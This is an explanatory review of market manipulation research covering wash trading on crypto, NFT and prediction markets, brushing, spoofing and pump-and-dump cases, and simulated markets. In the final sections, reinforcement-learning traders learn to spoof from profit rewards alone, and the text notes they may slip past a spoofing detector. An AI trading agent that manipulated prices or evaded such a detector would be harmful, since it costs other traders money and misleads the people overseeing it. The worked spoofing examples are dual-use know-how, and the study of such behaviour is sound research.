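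A loop can also arise by chance, so Victor and Weintraud kept only groups of accounts that had traded in loops at least 100 times. Within each group, they looked for sets of trades, made within an hour, a day or a week, that left every account with almost the same holdings as before. They allowed a difference of up to 1% of the average trade size, since wash traders may vary the amounts a little and lose some money to fees.

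They found $159 million of wash trading, which they consider a lower bound because their cut-offs were strict. It made up 4% of the trades on IDEX and 1.3% on EtherDelta. On EtherDelta, most of these were trades an account made with itself, which the exchange could easily have blocked. For about a tenth of EtherDelta's tokens, almost all trading was wash trading. The wash traders paid the two exchanges about $480,000 in fees, or 0.3 cents per dollar of faked volume.

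The sizes of trades on both exchanges looked natural, with the usual peaks at round numbers, so Victor and Weintraud concluded that tests based on trade size would probably help little there. The sizes may have looked natural because wash trades were a small part of the total, and perhaps also because customers made them by hand, whereas an exchange inflating its own volume would need a program to make enough trades.

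Loops are even easier to find with non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique digital items such as pictures, because each one can be followed from owner to owner, unlike interchangeable bitcoins. *NFT Wash Trading* (von Wachter, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) traced the items in 52 large collections from 2018 to November 2021. It flagged sales that returned an item to an earlier owner, and chains of sales within 12 hours at almost the same price.

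This method flagged 2.04% of sales, worth $149.5 million. About half of the loops closed within a day, and the typical two-step loop took around four hours, which suggested to von Wachter and colleagues that people were trading by hand. The next sale after a flagged one was 31% more expensive on average, but prices were rising everywhere at the time, and for most collections a regression found no significant effect of the wash trades on prices.

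Von Wachter and colleagues concluded that NFT wash trading might be less common than industry observers believed. They thought fees might be one reason, since marketplaces took several per cent of every sale. They added that fees deter wash trading only while the rewards for it are smaller than the fees.

### LooksRare pays people to trade

Their data end a few weeks before LooksRare, a new NFT marketplace, recorded its first sales in late December 2021. LooksRare tried to win customers from the market leader, OpenSea, by dividing a pool of its own tokens among traders in proportion to their volume. Two accounts could therefore sell the same picture back and forth at any price they liked and collect tokens each time.

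According to *Beyond the Surface* (2023), the analytics company Dune estimated that wash trading reached up to 80% of all NFT volume, peaking in January 2022. *NFT Bubbles* (2023), which also uses Dune's data, finds that most of the wash trading took place on marketplaces other than OpenSea, which had no such reward. The jump from 2% of sales to 80% of volume is partly due to the two studies' different methods and samples. But the timing is consistent with the reward playing a part, and it is hard to see why wash traders would otherwise have chosen a brand-new marketplace.

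Hemenway Falk and colleagues compared LooksRare, OpenSea and a third marketplace, Blur. They flagged a sale if any of the following was true:

- The buyer and the seller were the same account.
- The two accounts had swapped roles, so that the item went straight back.
- The buyer had bought the same item at least three times.
- Both accounts had received money from the same source, other than an exchange or a program.

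This flagged between 30% and 40% of sales on each marketplace, but those sales' share of the money traded varied far more, from 25% to 95%. Rewards based on volume could explain some of this difference, because one fake sale at $100,000 earns the same reward as a hundred at $1,000 and takes much less effort. By May 2024, LooksRare had recorded a total of $4.86 billion of trading. Hemenway Falk and colleagues collected about 402,000 sales there, which works out at roughly $12,000 per sale, compared with about $1,700 on OpenSea. These averages are rough because the sales and the dollar totals cover slightly different periods.

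A third of sales on OpenSea still seems high for a marketplace without a reward, and it is many times what von Wachter and colleagues found. The last of the four rules may be too broad, because two friends who received money from a third would fail it even if they then made an honest sale.

NFT sales also show that the first-digit test is unreliable. Hemenway Falk and colleagues found that honest and fake NFT sales both depart from Benford's law. *NFT Bubbles* applied the test to its own sample and found no departure, even though Dune had identified wash trading in the market.

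### Polymarket

Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, buy "Yes" or "No" shares in a question, and each share pays $1 if its answer is right. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers all 67.7 million trades on Polymarket's order books from November 2022 to October 2025. Polymarket began blocking accounts from trading with themselves in April 2023, so a wash trader after that needed at least two accounts.

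Sirolly and colleagues' method doesn't look for loops. It relies on the idea that wash traders quickly get rid of what they buy and trade mostly with others who do the same. Each account starts with a score between 0 and 1, which is the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once, meaning that it got rid of nearly everything it held. Many honest traders score highly at this stage, including market makers. The method then recalculates every score as

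new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of trading partners

where partners count in proportion to the volume traded with them. It repeats this until the scores settle. A market maker who always closes her positions starts at 1, but if her customers average 0.4, she ends at 0.7. An account that always closes its positions and trades only with others like itself stays at 1.

A trade counts as a likely wash trade if both accounts score above a cut-off. For each market, the method sets the cut-off between 0.8 and 0.99 so that accounts above it trade as little as possible with accounts below it. If no cut-off separates the two groups well enough, the method flags no trades in that market.

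The method flagged about 24% of all the shares ever traded on Polymarket. The weekly percentage began to rise in July 2024, reached nearly 60% in December and stayed high until late April 2025. It then fell below 5% before rising to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, sports markets had the highest percentage, at 45%, and cryptocurrency markets had the lowest of the large categories, at 3%.

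These percentages are based on the number of shares traded, not their dollar value. People faking volume have good reason to trade the cheapest shares, because a thousand shares at a tenth of a cent cost $1 and add 1,000 to the volume, which Polymarket displayed with a dollar sign. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would become president of Romania, traders exchanged 326.5 million shares for only $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of those shares.

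Sirolly and colleagues had no list of known wash trades to check their results against, so they looked for accounts that sent money directly to each other, which suggests a common owner. One group of 1,028 such accounts traded $407 million, almost entirely in sports markets, and lost $511 in total. Its money came from a single account, which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others. For one week in October 2024, the group made up 70% of the dollar volume in sports markets. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading within the group.

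The method did much worse on some other groups. One account sold 12,000 shares and bought them back 280 times, but it always kept at least 3,000, so it never closed its position. The method flagged none of the trading in that account's group. Another group, of 890 accounts, passed shares around in triangles and sometimes held them until the question was settled. The method caught only 9% of that group's internal volume, while Victor and Weintraud's loop method caught 72%. Across Polymarket, though, the loop method found only 26.5% of the volume that Sirolly and colleagues flagged. Many fakers used each account only once or twice, or started by buying from an outsider, so their trades didn't form neat loops.

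The method also flagged nothing in the three largest markets, all about the 2024 US presidential election, because no cut-off worked well enough. The research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that wash trading made up around a third of the volume in the presidential market. The overall figure also depends on the settings. With a single cut-off for every market, it is 29% at 0.9 and 18% at 0.99.

The likely motive is another reward. Traders expected Polymarket to launch its own token and give some to past users, as many cryptocurrency companies do, perhaps according to how much they had traded. Polymarket confirmed the plan in October 2025. It charged no trading fees and did not check identities, so even a small chance of a reward could make faking worthwhile. A second possible motive is attention, because Polymarket's home page listed markets by their 24-hour volume. The flagged trading nearly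 stopped in the spring of 2025, and the reason is uncertain. Sirolly and colleagues suggest that Polymarket may have cracked down, or that the fakers may have learned to trade in ways the method misses.

### Firms that sell fake volume

The FBI ordered fake trades itself, so it did not have to work out which trades were fake. It created a token called NexFundAI and a company to go with it, and posed as a young business that wanted its token to look popular. It then hired three market makers, ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade, to inflate the trading volume, according to Crypto Valley Journal. Schwartz (2024) reported in *The FBI created its own crypto token called ‘NexFundAI’* that a judge unsealed charges against eighteen people and companies in October 2024.

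A fourth market maker, Gotbit, faced charges over a similar scheme for real clients. Prosecutors said it traded with itself through multiple accounts from 2018 to 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto market maker Gotbit and founder sentenced for fraud, manipulation*. The U.S. Department of Justice said clients paid the firm tens of millions of dollars. Gotbit admitted that it had traded to raise the price and volume of their tokens. Prosecutors also charged leaders of two of its clients, Robo Inu and Saitama.

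The founder of MyTrade pleaded guilty in October 2024, and a court sentenced CLS Global in April 2025. Gotbit was sentenced in June 2025, and its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, received eight months in prison. CryptoSlate reported that two of the firm's directors were then still under indictment and that the SEC had a separate civil case against the firm.

These cases establish that fake volume was a service with prices and regular customers, which the statistical studies can only infer. They provide little evidence of how common it was, because the undercover operation could only catch firms that were willing to sell to a stranger. More careful firms may have turned the FBI down or worked only for clients they knew, and an exchange can inflate its own volume without hiring anyone.

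### False orders in online shops

Sellers on retail platforms fake orders too, a practice known as brushing. The seller orders its own product through accounts it controls, or pays other people to order it and refunds them. Platforms often require proof of delivery, so the seller may post an empty box or a cheap trinket to a real address, sometimes a stranger's. Whoever placed the order can then leave a glowing review, which the platform marks as coming from a genuine buyer.

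Brushing can move a product up in search results, because platforms tend to favour products with many sales and good reviews. Suppose a new product has 20 orders and its closest rival has 100, and the platform ranks them by orders alone. The seller needs 81 false orders to overtake the rival. If each costs $3 in postage and fees, the seller spends $243, which it recovers after 49 extra real sales at a profit of $5 each. Those sales help keep the product near the top, so the seller can stop placing false orders.

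This also makes the effect of brushing difficult to measure. Once real customers arrive, anyone studying the product's history has to guess how many of its later, genuine sales would have happened without brushing. Shops also have no public ledger like a blockchain's. The platform can see which accounts share a payment card or an address, and the delivery company knows what the parcels weighed, but a customer sees only the total number of orders.

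## False orders, pushed prices and false promotion in human markets

Spoofing, pushed prices and pump and dumps involve real orders and real trades, unlike wash trades, which put false entries in the record. An investigator therefore has to work out why the traders made them, often by reading their emails or finding out what else they held at the time.

### Spoofing, order by order

Suppose a stock's order book contains bids for 1,000 shares at $10.00 and 1,000 at $9.99, and offers of 1,000 at $10.02 and 1,000 at $10.04. A trader with 1,000 shares could sell them immediately for $10.00 each, but she wants $10.03.

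| Step | What happens | Shares bid for | Shares on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She offers her 1,000 shares at $10.03 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | She bids for 5,000 shares at each of $9.98, $9.97 and $9.96 | 17,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | Other traders expect the price to rise, so they buy the shares offered at $10.02 and then hers at $10.03 | 17,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | She cancels all three of her bids | 2,000 | 1,000 |

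She makes an extra $30. She can then do the reverse, placing a small genuine bid and large false offers to buy the shares back cheaply.

Her false bids are fairly safe because sellers trade with the two better bids first. But if somebody sells 7,000 shares at once before she cancels, she has to buy 5,000 of them at $9.98. If the price then settles at $9.90, she loses $400, more than she earns from thirteen successful rounds. Spoofing therefore suits traders who can cancel quickly, and a program can cancel much faster than a person.

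How easily traders can fake demand also depends on how much of the order book an exchange shows. If it publishes the total number of shares bid for but not every order's price, a bid far below the market adds as much to the total as one close to it, with almost no chance of trading. Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, studied spoofing on the Korea Exchange using complete records of orders and trades that identified each account. They found that investors placed orders with little chance of trading that made the book look heavily imbalanced under the exchange's disclosure rule at the time. Because the records include accounts that no regulator ever accused, they are better than court cases for measuring how common spoofing is, but Lee and colleagues had to infer the traders' intent from their orders.

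Intent is much less in doubt at JPMorgan Chase. The bank admitted wrongdoing in a 2020 settlement that covered 15 traders (Schoenberg and Robinson, 2020, *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve 'spoofing' case*). According to the CFTC (2020), traders on its precious metals and US Treasuries desks, including the heads of both, placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders for gold, silver, platinum, palladium and government debt futures from at least 2008 to 2016. They used these orders to get their genuine ones filled, as in the example above.

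The bank agreed to pay $920.2 million, including $311.7 million in restitution to victims, $172.0 million in surrendered gains and a $436.4 million penalty. If the first two figures are close to the true losses and gains, the victims lost nearly twice as much as the bank made. The bank had plenty of warning from its own surveillance alerts, a trader's allegation of misconduct, and inquiries by the CFTC and the exchange operator CME. The CFTC found that the bank's early responses misled investigators, although the bank later cooperated.

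### Athena's last two seconds

Athena Capital Research, a small New York firm, used software to push closing prices on the Nasdaq stock exchange. The SEC (2014) called the case its first for manipulation against a high-frequency trading firm, whose programs trade in fractions of a second.

Nasdaq sets each share's closing price in an auction. As Carberry, Little and Pell (2014) explain in *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm*, the exchange starts announcing imbalances between buy and sell orders ten minutes before the auction, so that traders can fill them. If people want to buy 10,000 more shares at the close than others want to sell, a firm can offer to sell them 10,000 in the auction. It doesn't need to own the shares yet, because it can buy them in the ordinary market before the close.

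This is a useful service, but the firm gains if its own purchases raise the auction price. Suppose the share trades at $20.00, and Athena buys 10,000 shares in the last two seconds, pushing the price to $20.04 and paying $20.02 on average. The auction price stays close to the last ordinary trade, so Athena sells the shares at about $20.04 and makes $200. Its sales don't push the price back down, because the buyers are already waiting in the auction. Like the linked contract described earlier, the auction order lets a trader profit from a price it has moved. Buying at the last moment also gives other traders almost no time to respond.

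Athena named the program that did this "Gravy." From June to December 2009, the firm accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected shares in the final seconds. Other programs, called "Collars," gave Athena's auction orders priority over competitors' orders, and more than 98% of Athena's auction orders were at least partly filled. Athena paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

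Gravy placed the orders, but people designed it and knew what it did to prices. In internal emails they called it "owning the game".

### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

In an interim order of 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, accused the US trading firm Jane Street of pushing a share index to profit from options. The National Stock Exchange of India reproduces the order in *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) discusses the case as algorithmic manipulation, though SEBI attributes the strategies to the firm.

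Bank Nifty is an index of 12 bank shares. A call option on it gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains value when it falls. On 17 January 2024, when one set of these options expired, trading in them was equivalent to 353 times the value of trading in the 12 shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded all three of the largest shares. Somebody who moved prices in the relatively small share market could therefore also move prices in the far larger options market.

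The index had opened about 3% lower that morning, after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. SEBI alleges that Jane Street then acted in two stages:

- Between 9:15 and 11:47, it bought 43.7 billion rupees (roughly $500 million) of the shares and of futures on them. This supported the index, which made puts cheaper and calls more expensive. Meanwhile, it bought puts and sold calls, building a bet against the index equivalent to 321 billion rupees (about $3.8 billion).
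- From 11:49 until the market closed at 15:30, it sold almost all of the shares and futures at a loss. This pushed the index down and made its options more valuable.

The firm made 7.35 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options that day, or almost $90 million.

Buying shares while betting against their index can be legitimate arbitrage. If the options imply a higher index level than the shares do, a trader can buy the shares, make an equal bet against the index with options, and profit from the difference whichever way the market moves. This keeps the two markets' prices in line. But Jane Street's bet against the index was 7.3 times as large as its share purchases, so the shares offset only a small part of it, and the firm stood to gain a lot if the index fell.

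SEBI's estimate of how far Jane Street moved prices is less convincing. SEBI took the difference between the price of each Jane Street trade and the price of the trade before it, then added up these differences. In ICICI Bank shares, the total was +1,653 rupees for Jane Street and −1,659 rupees for everyone else, while the price fell by 6 rupees. For the whole index, Jane Street's total was 49,048 points, which is more than the level of the index. A steady buyer will tend to get a large positive total even if it has no lasting effect on the price, because each time it buys at the offer after somebody else has sold at the bid, the gap between the two prices counts as its impact. The timing of the trades, their share of the market and the size of the options bet seem like better evidence.

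From January 2023 to March 2025, the firm earned 433 billion rupees from index options in India and lost 77 billion in shares and futures. Its total trading gains were worth $4.3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). SEBI seized 48.4 billion rupees ($570 million at the time), about 13% of that total, as unlawful gains. It alleged that the firm used the two-stage strategy on 15 days and, on three others, pushed the index near the close to benefit its options. It found the same late-session pattern in another index, the Nifty, on three days in May 2025.

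Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that the shares rose and fell regardless of its trading, and that they rose when it sold, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). ICICI Bank shares fell while the firm was buying them, which fits this defence but also SEBI's claim that they would otherwise have fallen further. To settle this, the two sides would need to estimate what the index would have done without the firm's trades.

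The firm also says that surveillance reports by the exchange and one of SEBI's own departments found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Those reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes the day SEBI examined most closely. SEBI replied that the firm had enough material to answer the allegations and should explain its trades (Business Standard, 2026, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*).

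SEBI is still investigating Jane Street and has not yet issued a show-cause notice, which would require the firm to answer formal charges. SEBI lifted its trading ban after the firm deposited the money, but in October 2026 the firm had still not resumed trading in India. Joshi reports in *SAT directs SEBI to share missing trade logs* that on 9 December 2026 the tribunal ordered SEBI to hand over missing trading records and anonymised details of the orders on the other side of the firm's trades. The tribunal also refused the firm's request for complaints, surveillance alerts and internal deliberations.

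### What regulators find and what they miss

Regulators can get evidence that academics rarely see. The SEC had Athena's emails, and two former JPMorgan traders signed agreements to cooperate with the CFTC. Such evidence can show what traders were trying to do and how a scheme worked. Regulators can also see a firm's positions across several markets, which they need to distinguish a losing trade meant to move a price from an ordinary bad trade.

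These cases are much weaker evidence of how common manipulation is. SEBI began looking at Jane Street after news reports about a lawsuit in which the firm accused others of using its secret Indian options strategy. SEBI then ranked the firm's trading days by profit and examined expiry days among the top 30. This is a sensible way to look for manipulation, but it would miss attempts that failed or earned little. SEBI says high profits do not prove wrongdoing. The wider investigation will cover more days and possibly more indices, according to Informist Media.

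Smaller firms may use similar strategies. In September 2026, SEBI acted against two related Indian entities that it accused of distorting futures prices to profit from options on less heavily traded shares, according to *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

Even obvious schemes can last for years. JPMorgan's traders spoofed for at least eight years despite the alerts, and the SEC announced its case against Athena almost five years after the trading had stopped. Carberry and colleagues suggest that the amount of high-frequency trading data may have slowed the SEC, or that the SEC had only recently begun to pay attention to such firms. Regulators may never bring a case against traders who hide their intentions better.

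This makes it hard to know whether penalties are large enough. If JPMorgan really gained $172 million, the prospect of paying $920 million in total would deter a bank that cared only about money and expected at least a 19% chance of being caught. Nobody knows what the chance was. The individual traders also had their careers and possibly their freedom to lose, so a lower chance may have been enough to deter them.

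### Pump groups

Cryptocurrency pump groups announce their schemes in advance, so researchers can find the schemes without waiting for a regulator. Li, Shin and Wang (2024), in *Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Schemes*, searched internet forums for these groups and read all the messages in their channels on the messaging app Telegram. They studied 500 pumps on three large exchanges (Binance, Bittrex and Yobit) in 2017 and 2018, and 1,496 on PancakeSwap, a blockchain-based exchange, in 2020 and 2021. They had to leave out groups that had already disappeared and many pumps for which they had no trading data.

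On 4 July 2018, a group called Big Pump Signal told its more than 70,000 followers that it would pump a coin on Binance at 7 p.m. It named the coin, Nexus, three seconds before the hour. The price jumped 52%, and ten minutes later it had fallen by about a quarter from its peak. People made 4,153 trades worth about $1.5 million in that time, after almost no trading in the previous hour.

On the three large exchanges, pumps raised prices by more than 25% on average and trading volume more than a hundredfold. Most of the initial effect disappeared within an hour. Prices also started to rise several minutes before the announcement, by around 5% on the large exchanges and 20% on PancakeSwap. Li and colleagues think this is probably because organisers and paying members, who know the coin in advance, buy it first. People who bought in the ten minutes before an announcement made average returns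 of about 18% on the large exchanges and 152% on PancakeSwap. Together they earned about $10,000 per pump on the large exchanges and $1,300 on PancakeSwap.

Pump organisers usually spread no false news about the coin, and many of their channels have "pump" in their names, but they mislead people about how much they are likely to earn. When groups on the large exchanges stated a target return, it averaged 212%, far more than pumps usually achieved. Some also sold or gave certain members earlier access to the signal without making this clear to the rest. One group sent it 3.5 seconds early to anyone who had recruited 50 others.

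These schemes differ from Allen and Gale's trade-based manipulation because the followers' purchases, more than the organisers', appear to push up the price. The organisers can buy before most of the rise and sell to the followers they invited, so they largely avoid driving the price back down with their own sales.

Most outsiders lose money. When Li and colleagues averaged returns across pumps, only people who bought within the first 20 or 30 seconds made a profit. They also followed individual accounts using PancakeSwap's records. About 95% of outsiders' entries there came more than 20 seconds after the announcement, and these lost 41% on average, while earlier entries lost 9.5%. The results for early buyers differ, perhaps because pumps with more participants count for more in the account-level calculation.

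Among outsiders who bought late, those who had made a profit were 14 percentage points more likely to join the same channel's next pump (the overall rate was about 10%). They also lost more in it on average. Li and colleagues interpret this as naive reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what made them money last time even if they were just lucky.

Two exchanges' changes of policy help show how pumps affect everyone else. In November 2017, Bittrex threatened to close the accounts of people who took part in them. In October 2018, Yobit did the opposite and announced that it would itself pump coins chosen at random. For each event, Li and colleagues matched coins listed on the exchange with similar coins that were not, and compared how their prices and volumes changed:

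| Event | Change in price relative to similar coins | Change in volume relative to similar coins |
|---|---|---|
| Bittrex bans pumps | 6.3% to 15.1% higher | 22.5% to 36.0% higher |
| Yobit announces its own pumps | 12.1% to 15.5% lower | 34.3% to 44.3% lower |

The ranges come from measuring the changes over shorter and longer periods. The number of pumps on Bittrex also fell sharply after the ban, which suggests that an exchange can enforce such a ban.

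Coins listed on an exchange might differ from other coins in ways that matching doesn't control for. Li and colleagues therefore compared the same coins across exchanges, and found that volume rose on Bittrex and fell on Yobit relative to other exchanges. Prices didn't diverge significantly, but one would expect them to stay close because traders can buy a coin on one exchange and sell it on another.

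Other factors may have influenced both events, though. Bittrex changed some other trading rules at the same time, although Li and colleagues think these changes mattered little. Yobit's customers may have reacted more to learning that the exchange itself planned to manipulate prices than to the prospect of more pumps. Li and colleagues read 210 Twitter replies to Yobit's announcement and found no positive ones.

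## Simulated markets in which learning traders discover manipulation

People devised the schemes described so far, even when they used programs to place the orders. Researchers build simulated markets to find out whether a program can devise such a scheme by itself. In these markets, they set the program's reward and can record everything it does. But they also write the market's rules, so they may have supplied the manipulation themselves, either as an action the program can choose or as part of its reward.

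### Manipulation supplied by the designers

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, modelled a spoofer as a reinforcement-learning trader. The trader holds two kinds of futures contract in a rising market and moves around a small grid, where each square stands for a level of growth in her portfolio. Ordinary purchases and sales move her one square at a time, but an obstacle representing a lack of people to trade with blocks one square. She can also choose ready-made actions such as "Manipulative Buy", which move the obstacle out of her way. She therefore learns when spoofing is profitable but doesn't have to work out how to do it, so the model can't show that a trader would discover spoofing unaided. It can help a regulator study how costs affect the choice to spoof.

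A reward can supply the manipulation too. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of trader on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. They gave the type they call the manipulator a bonus of

κ × |change in the fraction of its money invested|

so it earns the same bonus for going from fully invested to half invested as for going back again. It trades a lot because its reward pays it to. In a small pilot, the manipulators had the fewest spells of heavy losses, but the longest. This is a consequence of the reward that Aldridge and colleagues chose, so it says nothing about whether a trader would discover manipulation. It also says nothing about harm to others, because the traders in this study can't move prices and never meet each other.

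*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) builds on the same three types and proves that a trader rewarded only for its returns never trades against a herd of trend-followers. Above a certain level of participation, it learns to follow the herd's trends, which prolongs market stress. Following a trend isn't manipulation, though, unless the trader also acts to mislead the herd.

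### A trader rewarded only for profit

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, left the manipulation out of both the actions and the reward. His simulated stock market contains:

- 500 "zero intelligence" traders, which bid and offer at random around their own valuations of the share
- 500 value traders, which compare the market price with their own valuations and trade on the difference
- 10 fast traders, which predict the next price movement from the order book.

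Only the ten order-book readers respond directly to orders that haven't traded.

Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand to check that spoofing could work in this market. The program used false bids to sell its shares at a higher price, and earned about $89,000 a day on average.

He then replaced it with a learner that used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation, and updates it after every attempt. It describes its situation with seven yes-or-no questions, including whether it holds shares, whether it could now sell them at its target profit, and whether it has unfilled orders. It has six actions:

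- buy a fixed number of shares immediately
- bid for a fixed number of shares slightly below the current price
- sell everything it holds
- cancel all its open orders
- replace its open bids with new ones near the current price
- do nothing.

Its reward is the gain or loss in dollars each time it sells, minus a small charge for each message it sends to the exchange. It picks actions at random, but prefers those with higher estimates. The probability of action a is

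P(a) = e^Q(a) / Σ e^Q(j)

where the sum runs over all the available actions j.

Each of these actions is ordinary by itself. Bidding below the current price, for example, is a normal way to buy cheaply. But the learner can also place such a bid when it already has shares to sell. Traders that read the order book then push up the price, and the learner earns a larger reward from selling. That reward raises its estimate of the earlier bid's value, making it more likely to bid in that situation again.

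Byrd trained the learner for ten simulated days, tested it for another ten, and repeated the experiment ten times. When its bids were for 1,500 shares, it earned an average of $120,997 a day, more than the spoofer he had written by hand. A restricted version that could only buy immediately, sell or wait earned $405, so nearly all of the profit depended on the ability to place and cancel bids.

The learner seems to have discovered the sequence of actions that makes up spoofing, but Byrd had chosen the situations it could recognize and the actions it could take with spoofing in mind. He had already checked that fixed rules using the same situations and actions could spoof at a profit, and replacing bids as the price moves is what a spoofer needs to do. Still, the reward had no term for bids or other traders' reactions, and the learner could have traded honestly instead, which also made money.

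With bids of 1,500 shares, the learner received only 2.4% of what the ten order-book readers lost. Nine of them lost an average of $547,000 a day each, and the tenth, which had the fastest connection, lost $101,000. Multiplying Byrd's averages by the number of traders gives a total loss of about $5 million a day. The rest of that money went to the other thousand traders, who had not caused the losses.

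### Training the trader not to spoof

Byrd wanted to help honest developers whose trading programs might learn to spoof by accident. A simple rule can't easily prevent this, because whether a bid is a spoof depends on what comes before and after it, so Byrd trained a neural network to recognise spoofing from sequences of 20 actions.

The network learned from simulated trading records in which about 3% of the sequences came from the hand-written spoofer. Its input for each action was only whether the trader had placed or cancelled an order, and whether the order was to buy or to sell. It misclassified 37 of about 520,000 sequences that Byrd had kept out of training. The task may have been easy, however. Byrd's description of the simulated population includes no market makers, who constantly cancel and replace their orders, so a network trained this way might mistake a real market maker for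 a spoofer.

The recogniser gives each sequence a score, Θ, between 0 and 1. The unrestricted learner averaged 0.755, while a set of honest trading rules scored zero. This supports Byrd's conclusion that the learner had begun to spoof, although it shows only that the learner behaved like Byrd's own spoofer.

Byrd then tried two ways of using the score to discourage spoofing. One reduces the reward, r, that the learner receives for a profitable sale:

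r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

If the learner makes $100,000 with a sequence that scores 0.9, its owner keeps all of it, but the learner learns as if it had made $10,000.

The other method, action reranking, changes how the learner chooses. Before each choice, the recogniser scores the recent sequence as it would look with each possible action added. The probability of action a then becomes

P(a) = e^(Q(a) × [1 − Θ(a)]) / Σ e^(Q(j) × [1 − Θ(j)])

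Suppose the learner has two actions to choose from, with estimates of 3 and 1. It would normally choose the first 88% of the time. If the first action would complete a sequence that scores 0.9, and the second would complete one that scores zero, the first action's estimate shrinks from 3 to 0.3 and the learner chooses it only 33% of the time. But the formula has the opposite effect when an action's estimate is negative, because a high score then brings the estimate closer to zero and makes the learner more likely to choose that action.

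The results below are daily averages, and the third column leaves out the fastest of the ten order-book readers. The unrestricted learner's profit and the readers' losses to it come from the runs with bids of 2,500 shares.

| Trader | Profit | Loss of each order-book reader | Recogniser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed rules | $517 | $1,654 | 0.000 |
| Restricted learner | $405 | $1,776 | 0.000 |
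| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | $756,587 | 0.755 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | $19,987 | $86,130 | 0.072 |
| Learner with reranked actions | $21,871 | $83,964 | 0.043 |

By this comparison, either remedy costs the developer about two-thirds of the profit. The cost is higher when measured against the unrestricted learner's best result, $120,997, which it earned with smaller bids. But both remedies eliminated the unrestricted learner's rare, very large losses, which Byrd thinks happened when other traders accepted its false bids.

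Byrd concludes that the learners with remedies stayed profitable without spoofing. The order-book readers' losses cast some doubt on this. 

These losses were still about 47 times as large as with the restricted learner. The learners may have spoofed occasionally or misled the readers in ways that the recogniser had never seen. Both remedies reward a learner for finding such methods, because a profitable sequence with a low score keeps nearly all of its value. Byrd acknowledges that the remedies can discourage only behaviour that the recogniser identifies.

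### Why the best strategy can include spoofing

Byrd studied one kind of learner in one simulated market. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas worked out when spoofing is part of the best possible strategy, so their result applies to any algorithm that finds that strategy.

In their model, a market maker decides at regular intervals what to do next. She knows how many shares she holds and whether the order book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. Buy-heavy means that there are more than twice as many shares at the best bid as at the best offer, and sell-heavy means the reverse. She can place a small or a large limit order on either side, trade immediately with a market order, or do nothing. After each step, her reward is

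change in wealth − αq²

where q is the number of shares she holds (negative if she has sold short) and α measures how much she dislikes the risk of holding them.

In Cartea and colleagues' model, a large order tilts the order book towards its own side by the time of the trader's next decision, while a small one doesn't. They assume that at most one unit of either order can trade, so both bring the same immediate reward, and the only reason to choose the large one is its effect on the book. They define spoofing as a large order on one side followed, at the next decision, by an order on the other side.

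No single action in the model is spoofing, so the algorithm has to find a sequence of actions that amounts to it. The model makes this easier by removing any unfilled order before the next decision, so the algorithm never has to learn to cancel.

Cartea and colleagues prove that the best strategy sometimes includes spoofing if three conditions hold:

- A sell order is most likely to trade when the book is buy-heavy and least likely when it is sell-heavy, and the reverse is true of a buy order.
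- When the book is buy-heavy, a sell order is more likely to trade than a buy order.
- When the book is sell-heavy, a buy order is more likely to trade than a sell order.

For a range of values of α, she should then spoof when she holds shares and the book is sell-heavy, or when she has sold short and the book is buy-heavy. If she dislikes risk too much, she never spoofs, because somebody might accept the large order and leave her with an even bigger position. Spoofing also stops being worthwhile as the gap between the best bid and the best offer shrinks towards zero, since she can then trade immediately at almost no cost.

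### Testing the conditions on Nasdaq

Cartea and colleagues checked these conditions with Nasdaq data from April 2023 for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla. They added imaginary orders to the back of the queue at the best bid and offer, and tracked whether each would have traded within five seconds, one second or half a second. For Cisco, the chances of trading within five seconds were:

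| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell order | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.7% |
| Buy order | 18.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |

Suppose the market maker wants to sell a Cisco share and the book is sell-heavy. If it stays that way, two attempts of five seconds each give her about a 13% chance of selling. If she spends the first five seconds on a large buy order instead, the book becomes buy-heavy and her sell order then has a 17.7% chance. But the buy order has an 18.5% chance of trading first, which would leave her with two shares to sell.

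The second and third conditions held for all six stocks at all three intervals. The first did too, apart from a difference of 0.01 percentage points for Tesla. So a suitable α exists for each stock, but the data can't show how many real market makers have preferences in that range.

With the average number of shares at the best prices, a trader would have to add about 125 shares to the bids to make Microsoft's book buy-heavy, but more than 3,600 to do the same for Intel. The model's assumption that only one unit of the order can trade therefore matters much more for Intel. A real spoofer in Intel could end up with thousands of unwanted shares, which would make spoofing less attractive than it is in the model.

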